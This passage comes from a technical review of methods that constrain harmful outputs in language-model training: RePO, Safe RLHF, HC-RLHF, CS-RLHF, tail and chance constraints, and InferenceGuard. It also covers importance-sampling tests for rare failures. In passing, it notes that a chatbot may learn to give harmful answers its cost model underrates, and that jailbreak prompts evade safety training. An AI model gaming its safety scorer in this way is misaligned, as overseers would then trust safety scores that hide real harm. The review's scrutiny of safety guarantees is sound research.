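To see whether this happens in training, Peng and colleagues selected three sets of prompts on which Alpaca-7B's mean cost started above zero, near zero and below zero. On the third set, the model already met the limit on mean cost, but nearly half of its responses were unsafe, and Safe RLHF did not make it safer. In the last steps of training with Safe RLHF, about a third of the 128 responses in each batch were still unsafe, compared with only a few under their own method.

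### Penalizing only unsafe responses

Their method, rectified policy optimization (RePO), penalizes only the positive part of the cost, so an even more cautious answer to the first prompt cannot offset the second. Each training step works as follows:

1. The chatbot answers a batch of prompts, and the reward and cost models score the answers.
2. For answers with a cost of zero or less, training tries only to increase the reward.
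3. For answers with a positive cost, training tries to increase (reward − λ × cost)/(1 + λ).
4. The penalty λ rises in proportion to the mean positive part of the cost, until it reaches a cap.

λ never falls, whereas a Lagrange multiplier can. It started at 1 and was capped at 15 for Alpaca-7B and at 80 for Llama3.2-3B, a newer and smaller model. The table compares RePO with Safe RLHF and SACPO. SACPO trains directly on comparisons, in separate steps for helpfulness and safety.

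| Starting model | Training | Change in mean reward | Mean cost | Safe by the cost model | Safe by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | – | 6.24 | 43.99% | 23.74% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.58% | 51.16% |
| Alpaca-7B | SACPO | −0.19 | −8.32 | 80.72% | 59.50% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.08% | 72.03% |
| Llama3.2-3B | Instruction training only | – | 7.51 | 41.59% | 21.98% |
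| Llama3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 76.74% | 45.91% |
| Llama3.2-3B | SACPO | +2.90 | 4.12 | 53.73% | 24.95% |
| Llama3.2-3B | RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91.46% | 68.60% |

On Alpaca-7B, Safe RLHF and RePO both brought the mean cost far below zero, and their means differed by only 1.35 points. But by the cost model's scores, 9.42% of Safe RLHF's responses were unsafe, compared with 3.92% of RePO's. On Llama3.2-3B, Safe RLHF's mean cost was 6.92 points below the limit, but 23% of its responses were unsafe.

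RePO and Safe RLHF differed in their training settings as well as in rectification, although Peng and colleagues treat the comparison as a test of rectification alone. For Alpaca-7B, they compared RePO with a model released by Dai and colleagues, which had different training settings. For Llama3.2-3B, they trained both versions themselves but used a learning rate 2.5 times as high for RePO.

### Two judges and two sets of prompts

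GPT-4o rated far fewer responses safe than the cost model did, mostly because it judged answers to different prompts. The cost model scored answers to test prompts from the same dataset as the training prompts. GPT-4o scored answers to only 100 of those test prompts and to about 400 prompts from four other collections. It rated 81% of Safe RLHF's answers and 94% of RePO's as safe on those 100 test prompts. On 100 prompts about physical safety, such as one asking for a reason to hold soda in your mouth for an hour to remove plaque, the figures were 22% and 49%.

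The gap between the two judges' results for Safe RLHF still seems too large to be chance. With 100 prompts, the 95% confidence interval around GPT-4o's 81% runs from about 72% to 87%, which excludes the cost model's 90.58%. For RePO, chance could explain the difference between 94% and 96.08%.

The cost model also provided the training signal, so the chatbot may have learned to give harmful answers that the cost model rates as less harmful than they are. Peng and colleagues did not use it on the other four collections because it might be inaccurate there. This possible inaccuracy limits what any constraint on its scores can guarantee, since users will also ask questions unlike those in its training data.

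GPT-4o's ratings do not measure safety alone. An answer counted as safe if it scored above 5 out of 10, but the instructions also asked for higher scores when an answer did what the user wanted. RePO did not lead in every category. On 40 controversial topics, GPT-4o rated 80.5% of SACPO's Alpaca answers as safe, compared with 67.5% of RePO's. On Llama3.2-3B, it rated 86% of RePO's answers and 73% of Safe RLHF's as safe on prompts from the training dataset's test set, but when it compared their answers directly, it preferred each method's 42% of the time.

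### From zero violations to 96%

Peng and colleagues prove that with an unlimited λ, their penalized problem is equivalent to requiring every response to have a cost of zero or less. The theorem describes the problem's exact solution, which training did not reach. Training also capped λ, but the cap probably does not explain the remaining 3.92%. In an exact optimum with λ = 15 and their KL penalty of β = 0.05, an unsafe response with a cost of 1 would be less likely by a factor of e^300, apart from any difference in reward.

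The division by 1 + λ in the training step may matter more. The weight on cost is λ/(1 + λ), which is 0.94 at λ = 15 and would stay below 1 even without a cap, so the update lacks the unlimited penalty that the proof needs. Training also made only one pass through the prompts, and an extra loss term pulled the chatbot toward the answers in its original instruction data. Finally, the 96.08% was measured on new prompts, and the theorem covers only those in the dataset.

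### Limits on each training example

*Every Sample Counts* (Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro, 2026) compares limits on each training example with the simpler option of tightening a limit on the mean. In its safety task, the chatbot must assign a refusal at least a set probability for every harmful prompt and at most a set probability for every harmless one. Each example has its own multiplier, which keeps rising while the example violates its limit. With a limit on the mean, all examples share one multiplier, so prompts the model already handles well get the same weight as those it handles badly.

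On new test prompts, the constraint loss over the worst 5% of cases averaged 0.09 with limits on individual responses, 0.31 with a limit on the mean, and 0.32 with a fixed penalty. A cost model from the Safe RLHF project classed 96% of responses as harmless with individual limits, and this figure varied by 2 points. With two different limits on the mean, it classed 53% and 78% as harmless, and the second figure varied by 30 points.

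In another task, ranking search results, Hounie and colleagues tightened the limit on the average and separately raised the fixed penalty. Each change reduced moderate violations, but the largest ones remained. At least in this task, a stricter limit on the average was not a substitute for individual limits.

Individual limits can conflict with helpfulness or be impossible to meet for unusual examples, so Hounie and colleagues also let the method relax each limit in exchange for a penalty. In the safety task, a smaller penalty brought the chatbot closer to its original helpful behavior but reduced the share of harmless responses from 77% to 60%. Even the strict version constrains only the probability of a refusal to each training prompt, so a harmful response to the same prompt may still be possible, and no proof covers prompts outside the training set.

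### A safety test that can reject the model

Engineers can also test a finished model and refuse to release it if it fails. HC-RLHF (high-confidence RLHF), the method by Chittepu and colleagues that may return "No Solution Found", does this with held-out prompts. A model that barely met the limit in training would often fail, so training uses a deliberately pessimistic condition:

mean cost + K × standard deviation of cost ≤ τ.

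Here τ is the limit, and K depends on the permitted failure rate, the batch size B and the number n of held-out prompts:

K = 4t_B/√B + 2t_n/√n.

The values t_B and t_n come from Student's t distribution and are both about 1.3 for a permitted failure rate of 10%. Chittepu and colleagues chose the factors 4 and 2 because they worked well in experiments. With a batch size of 64 and 4,000 held-out prompts, K is about 0.69. If costs have a standard deviation of 5, training must bring their mean about 3.4 points below the limit.

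The final test is less strict. It adds a margin to the measured mean equal to t_n times the standard deviation, divided by √n. In this example, the margin is only 0.1 points.

The confidence level applies only to the mean cost. Suppose a chatbot's ordinary answers have a mean cost of −5, but one answer in 100,000 is catastrophic. A test of 10,000 responses has about a 90% chance (0.99999^10,000) of containing no catastrophic answers, in which case the measured mean and standard deviation don't reflect them at all.

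A larger test would be more likely to reveal the catastrophe but would rarely change whether the chatbot passes. If the cost model gives the catastrophe a score of 20, the catastrophe raises the true mean by only 0.00025 points. The true mean still meets a limit of zero, so releasing the chatbot counts as a success under the theorem.

The true mean would exceed zero only if the catastrophe had a cost of more than 500,000. The chatbot should then fail, but it would pass about 90% of the time rather than the permitted 10%, because the theorem's bell-curve assumption does not hold for such a rare cost. Chittepu and colleagues mention Hoeffding's inequality as an alternative that is valid for any bounded cost. But if costs can reach 500,000, it adds about 5,400 points to the measured mean in a test of 10,000 responses, so no useful model would pass.

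Chittepu and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters 30 times without a failure, which puts the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate at 9.5%, just within the permitted 10%. This calculation assumes independent trials, but they drew each training set of 1,000 prompts by resampling the same data. Every candidate also passed the safety test, so the trials don't show whether the algorithm would reject a bad model.

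A separate experiment with Llama3.2-3B trained one model for each of five limits on the mean cost. Safe RLHF met the limits of 0, −4 and −7 but missed −9 and −12, while HC-RLHF met all five. GPT-4 compared the two methods' answers to 100 test prompts. It judged HC-RLHF's answer less harmful on 46 prompts and Safe RLHF's on 29, with 25 ties. It judged HC-RLHF's answer more helpful on 55 prompts and Safe RLHF's on 30.

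These limits are harder to interpret than those in Safe RLHF. Chittepu and colleagues trained their cost model only on comparisons and left out the loss term that makes zero the boundary between safe and unsafe answers. Comparisons alone do not determine where zero should lie, so the 97 to 99% of HC-RLHF's responses that scored as safe may include some that a rater would mark as unsafe.

### Cost models trained on comparisons or labels

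*Certifiable Safe RLHF* raises a different objection, that comparisons can push the cost of a safe answer above zero. When raters compare two safe answers, they must still mark one as more harmful, and training raises that answer's cost. A prompt with K answers has K(K − 1)/2 comparisons but only K safety labels, so comparisons increasingly outweigh labels as K grows.

The paper supports this with a small calculation. One safe answer has a fixed cost of −0.9. A second safe answer, which raters always find slightly more harmful, has an adjustable cost C. If N is the number of comparisons, the terms of the training loss that involve C are

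N log(1 + e^(−(C + 0.9))) + K log(1 + e^C).

Raising C lowers the first term and raises the second. With K = 5 and N = 10, the minimum is at about C = 0.1, so the cost model classifies the safe answer as unsafe.

This result depends on fixing the first answer's cost. If training can adjust both costs, it can move them to −10 and −5, for example. Both answers then count as safe, their order is correct, and every term in the loss is close to zero. So the calculation does not prove that comparison training has to misclassify safe answers, though such training may misclassify them when a network cannot adjust the costs so freely.

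CS-RLHF, the paper's method, replaces the cost model with a classifier that scores answers from 0 to 1 and was trained on 2,500 answers that people labeled safe or unsafe. In another experiment, the researchers retrained the classifier on Safe RLHF's data and compared it with Safe RLHF's cost model on 1,000 test answers. The cost model flagged all 534 unsafe answers but also 422 of the 466 safe ones. The classifier flagged 526 unsafe answers and 22 safe ones.

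The result for Safe RLHF's cost model amounts to an accuracy of 57.8%, which is hard to reconcile with the 84.5 to 95.6% that Dai and colleagues measured earlier for their cost models. The two groups may have used different versions of the model or different thresholds. Dai and colleagues had also tried using a safety classifier's output as the cost, which reduced harm much less than their combined loss did.

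### What "certifiable" covers

CS-RLHF also replaces the adjustable multiplier with a fixed penalty. It maximizes

E[R] − λ max(E[C] − d, 0),

where d is now the limit itself. The penalty still depends on the mean, so safety compensation remains possible. If d is 0.5, the score that separates safe from unsafe answers, then half of the answers could score 1 as long as the rest score 0. A much smaller d would be stricter, because the mean of scores near 0 and 1 is close to the share of unsafe answers.

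The main theorem states that if rewards are at most R_max and λ is at least R_max/ε, the optimal policy's mean cost is at most d + ε. The proof compares a policy that exceeds the limit d by more than ε with one that meets it. The first has a penalized score below R_max − λε, which is at most zero. The second has no penalty, so its score is at least zero if rewards cannot be negative. If rewards can be as low as −R_max, as the theorem allows, λ must be at least 2R_max/ε.

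For rewards between 0 and 10, the theorem requires a λ of 1,000 to guarantee that the mean cost exceeds the limit by at most 0.01. The researchers used a moderate λ without calculating R_max. When they tried λ = 30, every answer in the test had a safe score, but helpfulness fell sharply. With rewards up to 10, the theorem would still allow the mean cost to exceed the limit by 0.33 at this λ, a third of the whole scale, so the safe scores are an experimental result well beyond what the theorem guarantees.

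The researchers separated the effects of the new cost model and the new penalty by training four chatbots, whose answers people then judged.

| Cost model | Constraint method | Safe | Safe and helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Safe RLHF | 64.0% | 59.2% |
| Safe RLHF | CS-RLHF | 70.3% | 63.0% |
| CS-RLHF | Safe RLHF | 75.3% | 65.6% |
| CS-RLHF | CS-RLHF | 93.6% | 90.3% |

The new cost model alone helped more than the new penalty alone, and using both helped more than their separate effects combined. Even with both, 6.4% of the answers were unsafe. Across 1,172 prompts, people found CS-RLHF's answer less harmful than Safe RLHF's on 677 and more harmful on 455. On 120 new *jailbreak* prompts, which disguise a harmful request to get past a chatbot's training, CS-RLHF gave 14 unsafe answers and Safe RLHF gave 98. The classifier used to train CS-RLHF also labeled these answers, which may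 have favored CS-RLHF.

The paper also gives a guarantee for individual answers. The chatbot uses best-of-n sampling, but subtracts λ max(C − d, 0) from each candidate's reward before choosing. If at least one candidate's cost C is within the limit d and λ is large enough, the returned answer's cost is at most d + ε. The guarantee doesn't apply when every candidate is unsafe. If a chatbot answers a prompt safely only 20% of the time, this happens in about 11% of attempts with ten candidates.

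The guarantee also applies to the classifier's score, not to actual harm. When each method selected from ten candidate answers to each of 80 prompts, a human expert judged 76 of CS-RLHF's selections safe, compared with 49 of Safe RLHF's. In CS-RLHF's other four cases, either the chatbot had no safe candidate or it chose an unsafe one because of the scores.

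## Language model experiments on tail, chance and almost-sure constraints

Several research groups have trained or steered language models to meet constraints stricter than a limit on mean cost. Tail constraints limit the cost of the worst fraction of responses, chance constraints limit the share of bad responses, and almost-sure constraints limit the cost of every response. In most of these experiments, the implemented method enforced something weaker than the constraint's name suggests.

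### Training on the worst responses

Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025) brought CVaR into preference training with a small change to the usual procedure, described in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*. The model continues a batch of prompts and a reward model scores the responses. The first updates use the whole batch, so that the model also learns from its successes. Later updates use only the lowest-scoring responses, and their share of the batch shrinks steadily to a target fraction. With a batch of 100 and a target of 20%, the last updates use only the 20 worst responses.

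Most of the tests used GPT-2, a small, old model with 117 million parameters. In one task, the model had to continue movie reviews in a positive tone. For the most negative openings, the mean sentiment score of the continuations was −2.47 after supervised fine-tuning, −1.16 after ordinary RLHF and −0.44 after risk-averse training (higher is more positive). With GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, risk-averse training raised the score from −1.51 to −1.11 in a single training run. Two tasks about avoiding toxic text gave similar results. The risk-averse models were slightly worse at predicting ordinary text.

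These scores are averages over the prompts that a classifier ranked worst, not over the worst responses. If a model wrote something vile after one ordinary prompt in a thousand, the scores would not include it. Even on the worst prompts, a few vile continuations could have little effect on the mean.

The training objective is ambiguous in a related way, because CVaR, here the mean harm of the worst 1% of responses, can be computed over all responses together or separately for each prompt and then averaged. Suppose a chatbot always gives a catastrophic response, with a harm score of 1,000, to one prompt in a thousand, and gives harmless responses, scored 0, to the rest. The first calculation gives 100. The second gives 1, because the dangerous prompt's 1,000 is averaged with 999 zeros. If the same catastrophes were spread evenly over all prompts, both calculations would give 100. Chaudhary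 and colleagues rank the responses to different prompts together, which is closer to the first calculation. A later method uses the second.

### Choosing the risk level after training

*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lets a user choose the CVaR fraction α each time the model runs. The model receives α as an extra input, and a small network uses it to mix five sets of additional attention parameters. This adds about 1% to the parameter count of a 70-million-parameter model. Training uses Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula instead of ranking a batch, and a second network predicts the formula's threshold for each prompt and fraction.

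The researchers trained the model on fractions of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% and tested it on the fractions in between. The table gives some of their results for a safety task and for the movie reviews. Scores are the sign-reversed output of a cost model for the safety task and the probability of positive sentiment for the reviews. Each number is the mean over the worst 20% or 80% of responses, and higher is better.

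| Training | Safety, worst 20% | Safety, worst 80% | Reviews, worst 20% | Reviews, worst 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 10% | 8.48 | 9.14 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Fixed at 90% | 5.57 | 8.74 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| A separate model for each tested fraction | 8.58 | 9.21 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| One risk-conditioned model | 8.54 | 9.19 | 0.67 | 0.90 |

A single model therefore did almost as well as a set of specialized ones. Gemma 4, a language model used as an independent judge of the safety answers, rated the specialized models' answers better in 52 to 56% of comparisons.

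The case for an adjustable risk level is weaker than this agreement suggests. On the safety task, the model trained for the worst 10% also did better on the worst 80% than the model trained for the worst 90%. More lenient training therefore showed no benefit on this score, but the score measures only harm, and a lenient model might have been more helpful. The results on reviews do show a trade-off, but the difference at 80% is smaller than the variation between runs.

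Liu and colleagues also prove that if the model is within ε of the best possible CVaR at every trained fraction, it is within ε + 2Lh of the best at the fractions in between. Here h is the largest gap between trained fractions, and L measures how quickly CVaR can change with the fraction. The theorem covers only the trained range, which ended at 10%, and a one-in-a-thousand catastrophe has little weight in a tail that wide.

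### Comparing whole cost distributions

Chittepu and colleagues tested their relaxed version of stochastic dominance, which they call RAD, on Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters. The reference policy was the same model after supervised fine-tuning. RAD adds up the improvements in the cost quantiles, using weights that average to 1, and requires this total, G, to be at least κ. Training works as follows:

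1. The chatbot answers a batch of prompts, and a cost model scores the answers.
2. The algorithm sorts the scores into quantiles and compares them with the reference policy's quantiles. It smooths the comparison so that it has a usable gradient.
3. Each answer earns a bonus for every improved quantile that its cost does not exceed.
4. A Lagrange multiplier sets the size of the bonus and rises while G is below κ.

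Let B be the corresponding total for the quantiles that got worse. The weighted cost then falls by G − B, so it is certain to fall by κ only if B is zero. Suppose κ is 10 and the weights cover the worst 10% of responses, as they do for CVaR. If the better half of that tail improves by 20 points and the worse half deteriorates by 1,000, then G is 10 and the constraint holds, but CVaR has risen by 490. Apart from the effect of smoothing, step 3 gives no bonus for quantiles that have deteriorated, so training does not directly reward repairing them. Chittepu and colleagues write that B typically approaches zero as training converges.

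With uniform weights, the weighted cost is the mean cost, and RAD is looser than Safe RLHF's limit on the mean. The reference policy's mean cost was about zero, so Chittepu and colleagues gave Safe RLHF a limit of −10 to match κ = 10. Any policy with a mean of −10 or less has G − B of at least 10, so G is at least 10 and RAD's constraint also holds. But a policy that satisfies RAD's constraint can still exceed the limit on the mean if some quantiles get worse. It is therefore unsurprising that uniform weights brought no gain in the share of safe answers.

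| Method | Safe by the cost model | Less harmful than Safe RLHF | More harmful than Safe RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 55% | 11.5% | 68.1% |
| Safe RLHF | 93% | – | – |
| RAD, uniform weights | 92% | 38.0% | 39.8% |
| RAD, weight around the 90th percentile | 88% | 39.6% | 31.8% |
| RAD, CVaR of the worst 10% | 97% | 28.6% | 24.9% |
| RAD, exponentially rising weights | 96% | 28.0% | 19.9% |

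The last two columns come from HarmBench, a collection of prompts written to provoke harmful answers, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The remaining comparisons were ties. Chittepu and colleagues write that RAD models gave more safe answers than both baselines, but two of the versions in the table did not. The results for uniform weights and the 90th percentile also varied by 5 and 10 points across three training runs, while CVaR weighting gave 97% safe answers with almost no variation. Its lead on HarmBench was only 3.7 points, and each rate had a standard deviation of about 7 points, so the independent judge's results do not clearly confirm the advantage.

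The CVaR version also had a higher mean cost than Safe RLHF, achieving about 92% of Safe RLHF's reduction from the reference policy, but it gave fewer than half as many unsafe answers. This is good evidence that training can trade some average safety for a better tail. Safe RLHF's answers scored higher on helpfulness under the reward model. Unsafe answers were also fairly common, making up about 7% of Safe RLHF's answers, so the worst 10% included all of them.

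Chittepu and colleagues say they trained the cost model on comparisons with the standard loss, but they also say they followed Safe RLHF's procedure, which adds safety labels. If they used comparisons alone, the 97% figure has the same weakness as HC-RLHF's safe shares and is useful mainly for ranking the methods.

### A chance constraint on fine-tuning

The chance constraint that Entesari and Fazlyab put on fine-tuning lets at most 5% of 5,000 safe responses lose more than 0.1 nats of log-likelihood. If Δ is the drop for one response, the stricter condition that their algorithm enforces is

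mean of max(1 + 10(Δ − 0.1), 0) ≤ 0.05.

Since 10 × 0.1 is 1, the expression inside the maximum is simply 10Δ. Dividing both sides by 10 gives

mean of Δ⁺ ≤ 0.005,

where Δ⁺ is Δ if the response became less likely and 0 otherwise. By Markov's inequality, the share of responses with a drop above 0.1 is then at most 0.005/0.1, or 5%.

The chance constraint has become a constraint on the expected value of a cost that cannot be negative. Its advantage over a pure chance constraint is that the same limit also allows at most 0.5% of the responses to lose more than 1 nat. As in RePO, a response that becomes more likely cannot offset one that becomes less likely. But a single response could still lose the entire allowance of 25 nats, which would make it about 72 billion times less likely.

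The algorithm checks the condition on only ten safe responses at a time. If 5% of responses exceeded the threshold, 60% of these batches would contain none. One is always enough to break the limit, since a drop of 0.1 nats in one response out of ten gives a mean of 0.01. Entesari and Fazlyab set their filter to make every step bring the current batch back within the limit, to a linear approximation. Training therefore makes a strong correction on some batches and none on others.

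The main experiments used two Qwen 3.5 models and Llama 3.1. Each model first trained on the 5,000 safe responses to produce the reference model. It then trained on 1,000 examples, half of them harmful answers and the rest from one of three tasks (judging the sentiment of a review, sorting news by topic, or solving school math problems). A classifier checked the model's answers to 700 new harmful prompts. The table gives the share of answers the classifier flagged as harmful, with the range over the three tasks.

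| Model | Original model | Reference | Ordinary fine-tuning | With the constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5, 4 billion parameters | 43.0% | 35.0% | 54.5–63.7% | 34.0–36.0% |
| Qwen 3.5, 9 billion parameters | 43.4% | 54.6% | 67.0–68.1% | 53.6–54.8% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 55.3% | 78.6% | 89.4–91.5% | 77.6–79.4% |

The constraint prevented regression, as designed. Every result is within about one percentage point of the reference, even though half of the training data was harmful. On the sentiment task, when the harmful share of the data increased from 5% to 50%, the smaller Qwen model's harm rate rose only from 31.1% to 34.0% with the constraint, but from 42.5% to 54.6% without it.

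But preventing regression preserves the reference's faults. The models still gave harmful answers to between 34% and 79% of the test prompts. As measured by the classifier, the initial training on safe responses had made two of the three models more harmful than the original versions, and the constraint then kept them at that level.

The constraint had little effect on accuracy in the sentiment and news tasks but lowered it in math. The smaller Qwen model solved 63.3% of the math problems after ordinary fine-tuning and 26.7% with the constraint. Two rival methods kept harm about as low on this task, but their models solved only about 14% of the problems.

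It is unclear how much of the protection comes from limiting the tail. On the sentiment task, Entesari and Fazlyab varied the tolerance, which is supposed to limit failures, from 1% to 20%, and the harm rate stayed between 30.0% and 32.0% with no consistent trend. The repeated corrections toward safe responses may have mattered more than the exact constraint. Testing the same filter with a limit on the mean would have separated these two explanations, but none of the seven rival defenses in the main comparison does this.

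The constraint also covers only one fixed response to each prompt. A typical safe response of 100 words may have a probability below one in a billion, because there are so many ways to phrase a refusal. Keeping that probability within 10% of its former value therefore hardly limits what else the chatbot might write. Entesari and Fazlyab propose, as future work, a chance constraint on a reward model's scores of the chatbot's own answers.

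### An almost-sure guarantee and a 91% success rate

InferenceGuard, the budget-tracking method by Ji and colleagues, searches for a safe answer while a chatbot writes, without changing the chatbot's weights. Its main theorem, which extends the one for Sauté RL, is that if an optimal policy has a finite expected cost when exceeding the budget carries an infinite penalty, that policy stays within the budget with probability one.

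The assumption that such a policy exists is plausible for a chatbot, which could always give a short refusal. The theorem also requires nonnegative costs. The cost model in the experiments gave some negative scores, so this requirement is met only if the method sets those scores to zero before subtracting them from the budget.

The theorem describes the best possible policy. The program that ran in the tests approximates it with a search:

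1. The chatbot proposes 128 continuations, each 32 tokens long.
2. A *critic*, a network with about 0.7 billion parameters, predicts from the chatbot's internal state whether each answer will end within the budget and how good it will be. Continuations that it expects to fail get a large fixed penalty.
3. The program keeps the best quarter and extends them, up to a total of 128 tokens.
4. If no continuation passes, it tries once more and avoids the tokens that failed. After the second attempt, it goes on with whatever it has.

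Ji and colleagues tested the method on Alpaca-7B and on Beaver-7B-v3, which already had safety training. The table compares the method with rival methods on the same test prompts. Methods marked "multiplier" chose answers by a weighted sum of task score and cost, and those marked "budget rule" penalized any answer over the budget.

| Model | Method | Mean cost | Within the budget | Seconds per answer |
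|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 1.33 | 29.47% | 1.1 |
| Alpaca-7B | Search with a multiplier | −1.28 | 52.43% | 60 |
| Alpaca-7B | Best of 500, budget rule | 0.42 | 65.74% | 145 |
| Alpaca-7B | InferenceGuard, no critic | −0.63 | 88.14% | 65 |
| Alpaca-7B | InferenceGuard | −1.01 | 91.04% | 71 |
| Beaver-7B-v3 | None | −2.89 | 75.89% | 1.2 |
| Beaver-7B-v3 | Search with a multiplier | −4.21 | 87.35% | 64 |
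| Beaver-7B-v3 | Best of 200, budget rule | −2.98 | 97.76% | 58 |
| Beaver-7B-v3 | InferenceGuard, no critic | −2.96 | 99.7% | 39 |
| Beaver-7B-v3 | InferenceGuard | −2.94 | 100% | 39 |

The Beaver results clearly show that mean cost is a poor guide to individual answers. The search with a multiplier had a much lower mean cost than InferenceGuard, but one in eight of its answers exceeded the budget. A multiplier rewards making an already safe answer even safer, while cost has no effect under the budget rule until the budget runs out.

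On Alpaca, 9% of the answers broke a limit that, under the theorem, an optimal policy never breaks. The limited search is probably the main reason. Picking the best of 500 answers left a third of the prompts without a safe one. This would almost never happen if every answer to every prompt had the same 29% chance of being safe, so Alpaca must very rarely answer those prompts safely. If one in a thousand of its answers to such a prompt is safe, 128 independent samples will all be unsafe 88% of the time. InferenceGuard does better because it discards bad beginnings early, but it can still choose only among continuations that Alpaca generates.

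The critic can also discard a beginning that would have led to a safe answer, or keep one that can't lead to one. The finite penalty probably matters less here. As long as it is larger than any possible task cost, the program still ranks every passing candidate above every failing one.

The perfect score on Beaver is weaker than an almost-sure guarantee. If the score covers one answer to each of the dataset's 3,400 test prompts, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.09% (the 95% upper confidence bound). Ji and colleagues leave jailbreak prompts to future work.

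The score also measures agreement with a cost model that the search used. Suppose the cost model wrongly passes 1% of harmful answers. On a prompt where only one candidate in a thousand is safe, about ten harmful candidates pass for each safe one, so 91% of the answers that pass are harmful. Errors of this kind are most common on prompts where the search has to try the most candidates. The cost model can also pass useless text. One rival method, guided only by the cost model, kept 98.4% of Beaver's answers within the budget, but its reward score was close to zero and the published samples are barely grammatical.

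*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* limits only mean cost, so its guarantee is weaker. It estimates the Lagrange multiplier from a small set of prompts, and it describes the token-by-token version used to steer a chatbot as a heuristic without an exact guarantee.

### What each study limited, and who judged it

| Study | What training or search controlled | Over what | Judge |
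|---|---|---|---|
| Chaudhary and colleagues | Mean reward of the lowest-scoring share of a batch | Responses to many prompts together | Sentiment and toxicity classifiers |
| Liu and colleagues | CVaR at fractions from 10% to 90% | Responses to each prompt, then averaged over prompts | Reward and cost models, Gemma 4 |
| Chittepu and colleagues | Weighted improvement on a reference policy's costs | Quantiles of cost over all responses | Their own cost model, GPT-4o-mini |
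| Entesari and Fazlyab | Mean drop in log-likelihood, counting only drops | A fixed list of 5,000 safe responses | A harm classifier, on new prompts |
| Ji and colleagues | Total cost of each answer | Candidates found by a limited search | The cost model that guided the search |

Each of the first four methods controls a kind of average that gives bad outcomes more weight than a plain mean cost does. Only InferenceGuard checks individual answers against a limit, which it can do because it runs while the chatbot is in use. The others rely on what the model learned in training.

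All of the main results come from automated judges, so they would not include any failure the judges do not recognize. The tails were also wide, with a smallest CVaR fraction of 10% and a usual chance-constraint tolerance of 5%. These experiments show that tail-sensitive training can reduce failures that happen in several responses out of a hundred. If failures happened in one response out of 10,000, a test of 700 prompts with one answer each would contain none 93% of the time.

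## Tests that search for rare failures

A larger test is more likely to contain a rare failure, but its size must grow in inverse proportion to the failure rate engineers want to rule out. Several research groups have therefore built tests that search for failures instead of waiting for them to occur by chance.

### How many clean episodes a bound requires

The 3/n rule from earlier sections comes from a short calculation. If a system fails with probability p in each independent episode, the probability that n episodes contain no failure is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this probability 5%:

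(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

If the test contains one failure, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and with two failures to about 6.3/n. A system has to be much safer than the required limit to have a good chance of passing. A van that has a collision on one trip in 2 million meets a limit of one in a million, but it has only a 22% chance of completing the required 3 million trips without one. A van that has a collision on one trip in 30 million has a 90% chance.

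The episodes must also be independent and come from the same conditions as deployment. Asking a chatbot each of 1,000 questions 3,000 times produces 3 million answers but samples only 1,000 questions. If one question in 10,000 always leads to fatal advice, this test has a 90% chance of including none of those questions.

### Importance sampling with a learned failure predictor

*Importance sampling* tests difficult conditions more often than they occur and then corrects the estimate for the excess. Suppose one trip in a thousand involves low sun on a wet road, and engineers use this condition in 500 of 1,000 test trips. Each of those 500 trips gets a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 0.002. If 50 of them end in a collision, the estimated collision rate is 50 × 0.002/1,000, or one in 10,000. Ordinary sampling would take 10,000 trips, on average, to produce one collision.

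Engineers often don't know which conditions are difficult. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, trained a network to predict them. They tested two kinds of simulated agent. One drove on randomly generated tracks and failed if it hit a wall. The other controlled a humanoid body that started in a random posture and failed if it fell. The method works as follows:

1. While the agent is still training, record the starting condition of each episode, the stage of training, and whether the agent failed. Unfinished agents fail often, so the records contain many failures.
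2. Train a network f to predict the probability of failure from this information.
3. Draw a starting condition x from the ordinary distribution and accept it with probability √f(x). Repeat until one passes.
4. Run the finished agent from that condition. If it fails, add 1/√f(x) to a running total.
5. After T episodes, divide the total by T and multiply it by the average of √f over ordinary starting conditions.

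Step 3 saves effort because scoring a starting condition takes much less work than running an episode. The correction in steps 4 and 5 makes the estimate right on average even if f is inaccurate, as long as f is never zero where the agent can fail. If f is exact, the square root gives the estimate the smallest possible variance.

To find a single failure, the researchers used a simpler procedure, in which they drew many starting conditions and ran the agent from the one with the highest predicted risk. The table gives the expected number of episodes this search needs, as a median over five agents with the range in brackets. It also gives the number of episodes needed to estimate a failure rate to within a factor of three, 95% of the time.

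| Task | Method | Episodes to first failure | Episodes to estimate the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | Plain sampling | 1,000 (200–2,700) | 11,000 |
| Driving | Failure predictor | 5 (3–11) | 750 |
| Humanoid | Plain sampling | 110,000 (60,000–180,000) | 510,000 |
| Humanoid | Failure predictor | 33 (19–56) | 15,000 |

The predictor helps less with estimating the failure rate than with finding a failure, because an estimate has to cover every kind of failure in the right proportion, while a search can stop at the first one.

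Plain sampling can easily miss these failures. An agent that falls once in 110,000 episodes would have a 7% chance of completing a test of 300,000 episodes without a fall, and that test would be longer than the humanoid's entire training. When Uesato and colleagues compared 50 humanoid agents from different stages of training, plain sampling found no failure in 36 of them, so it could not rank those 36. With the predictor, the researchers chose an agent more than three times as reliable as the one chosen by plain sampling.

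They also reran the starting conditions that had caused failures during training. This usually found a humanoid failure within about 10,000 episodes, but it missed the remaining failures of one agent that had learned to handle all of its old ones.

The predictor has a similar weakness because it learns from less capable agents. If the finished agent fails in a new way, f may be low where those failures occur, so the test will rarely include them. Suppose the van in the example also collides on one *ordinary* trip in 10,000. The true collision rate is then about twice the estimate, but the 500 ordinary test trips have a 95% chance of including no collisions. Uesato and colleagues suggest running plain sampling alongside the predictor, which at most doubles the number of episodes.

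### Redwood Research's injury-avoidance study

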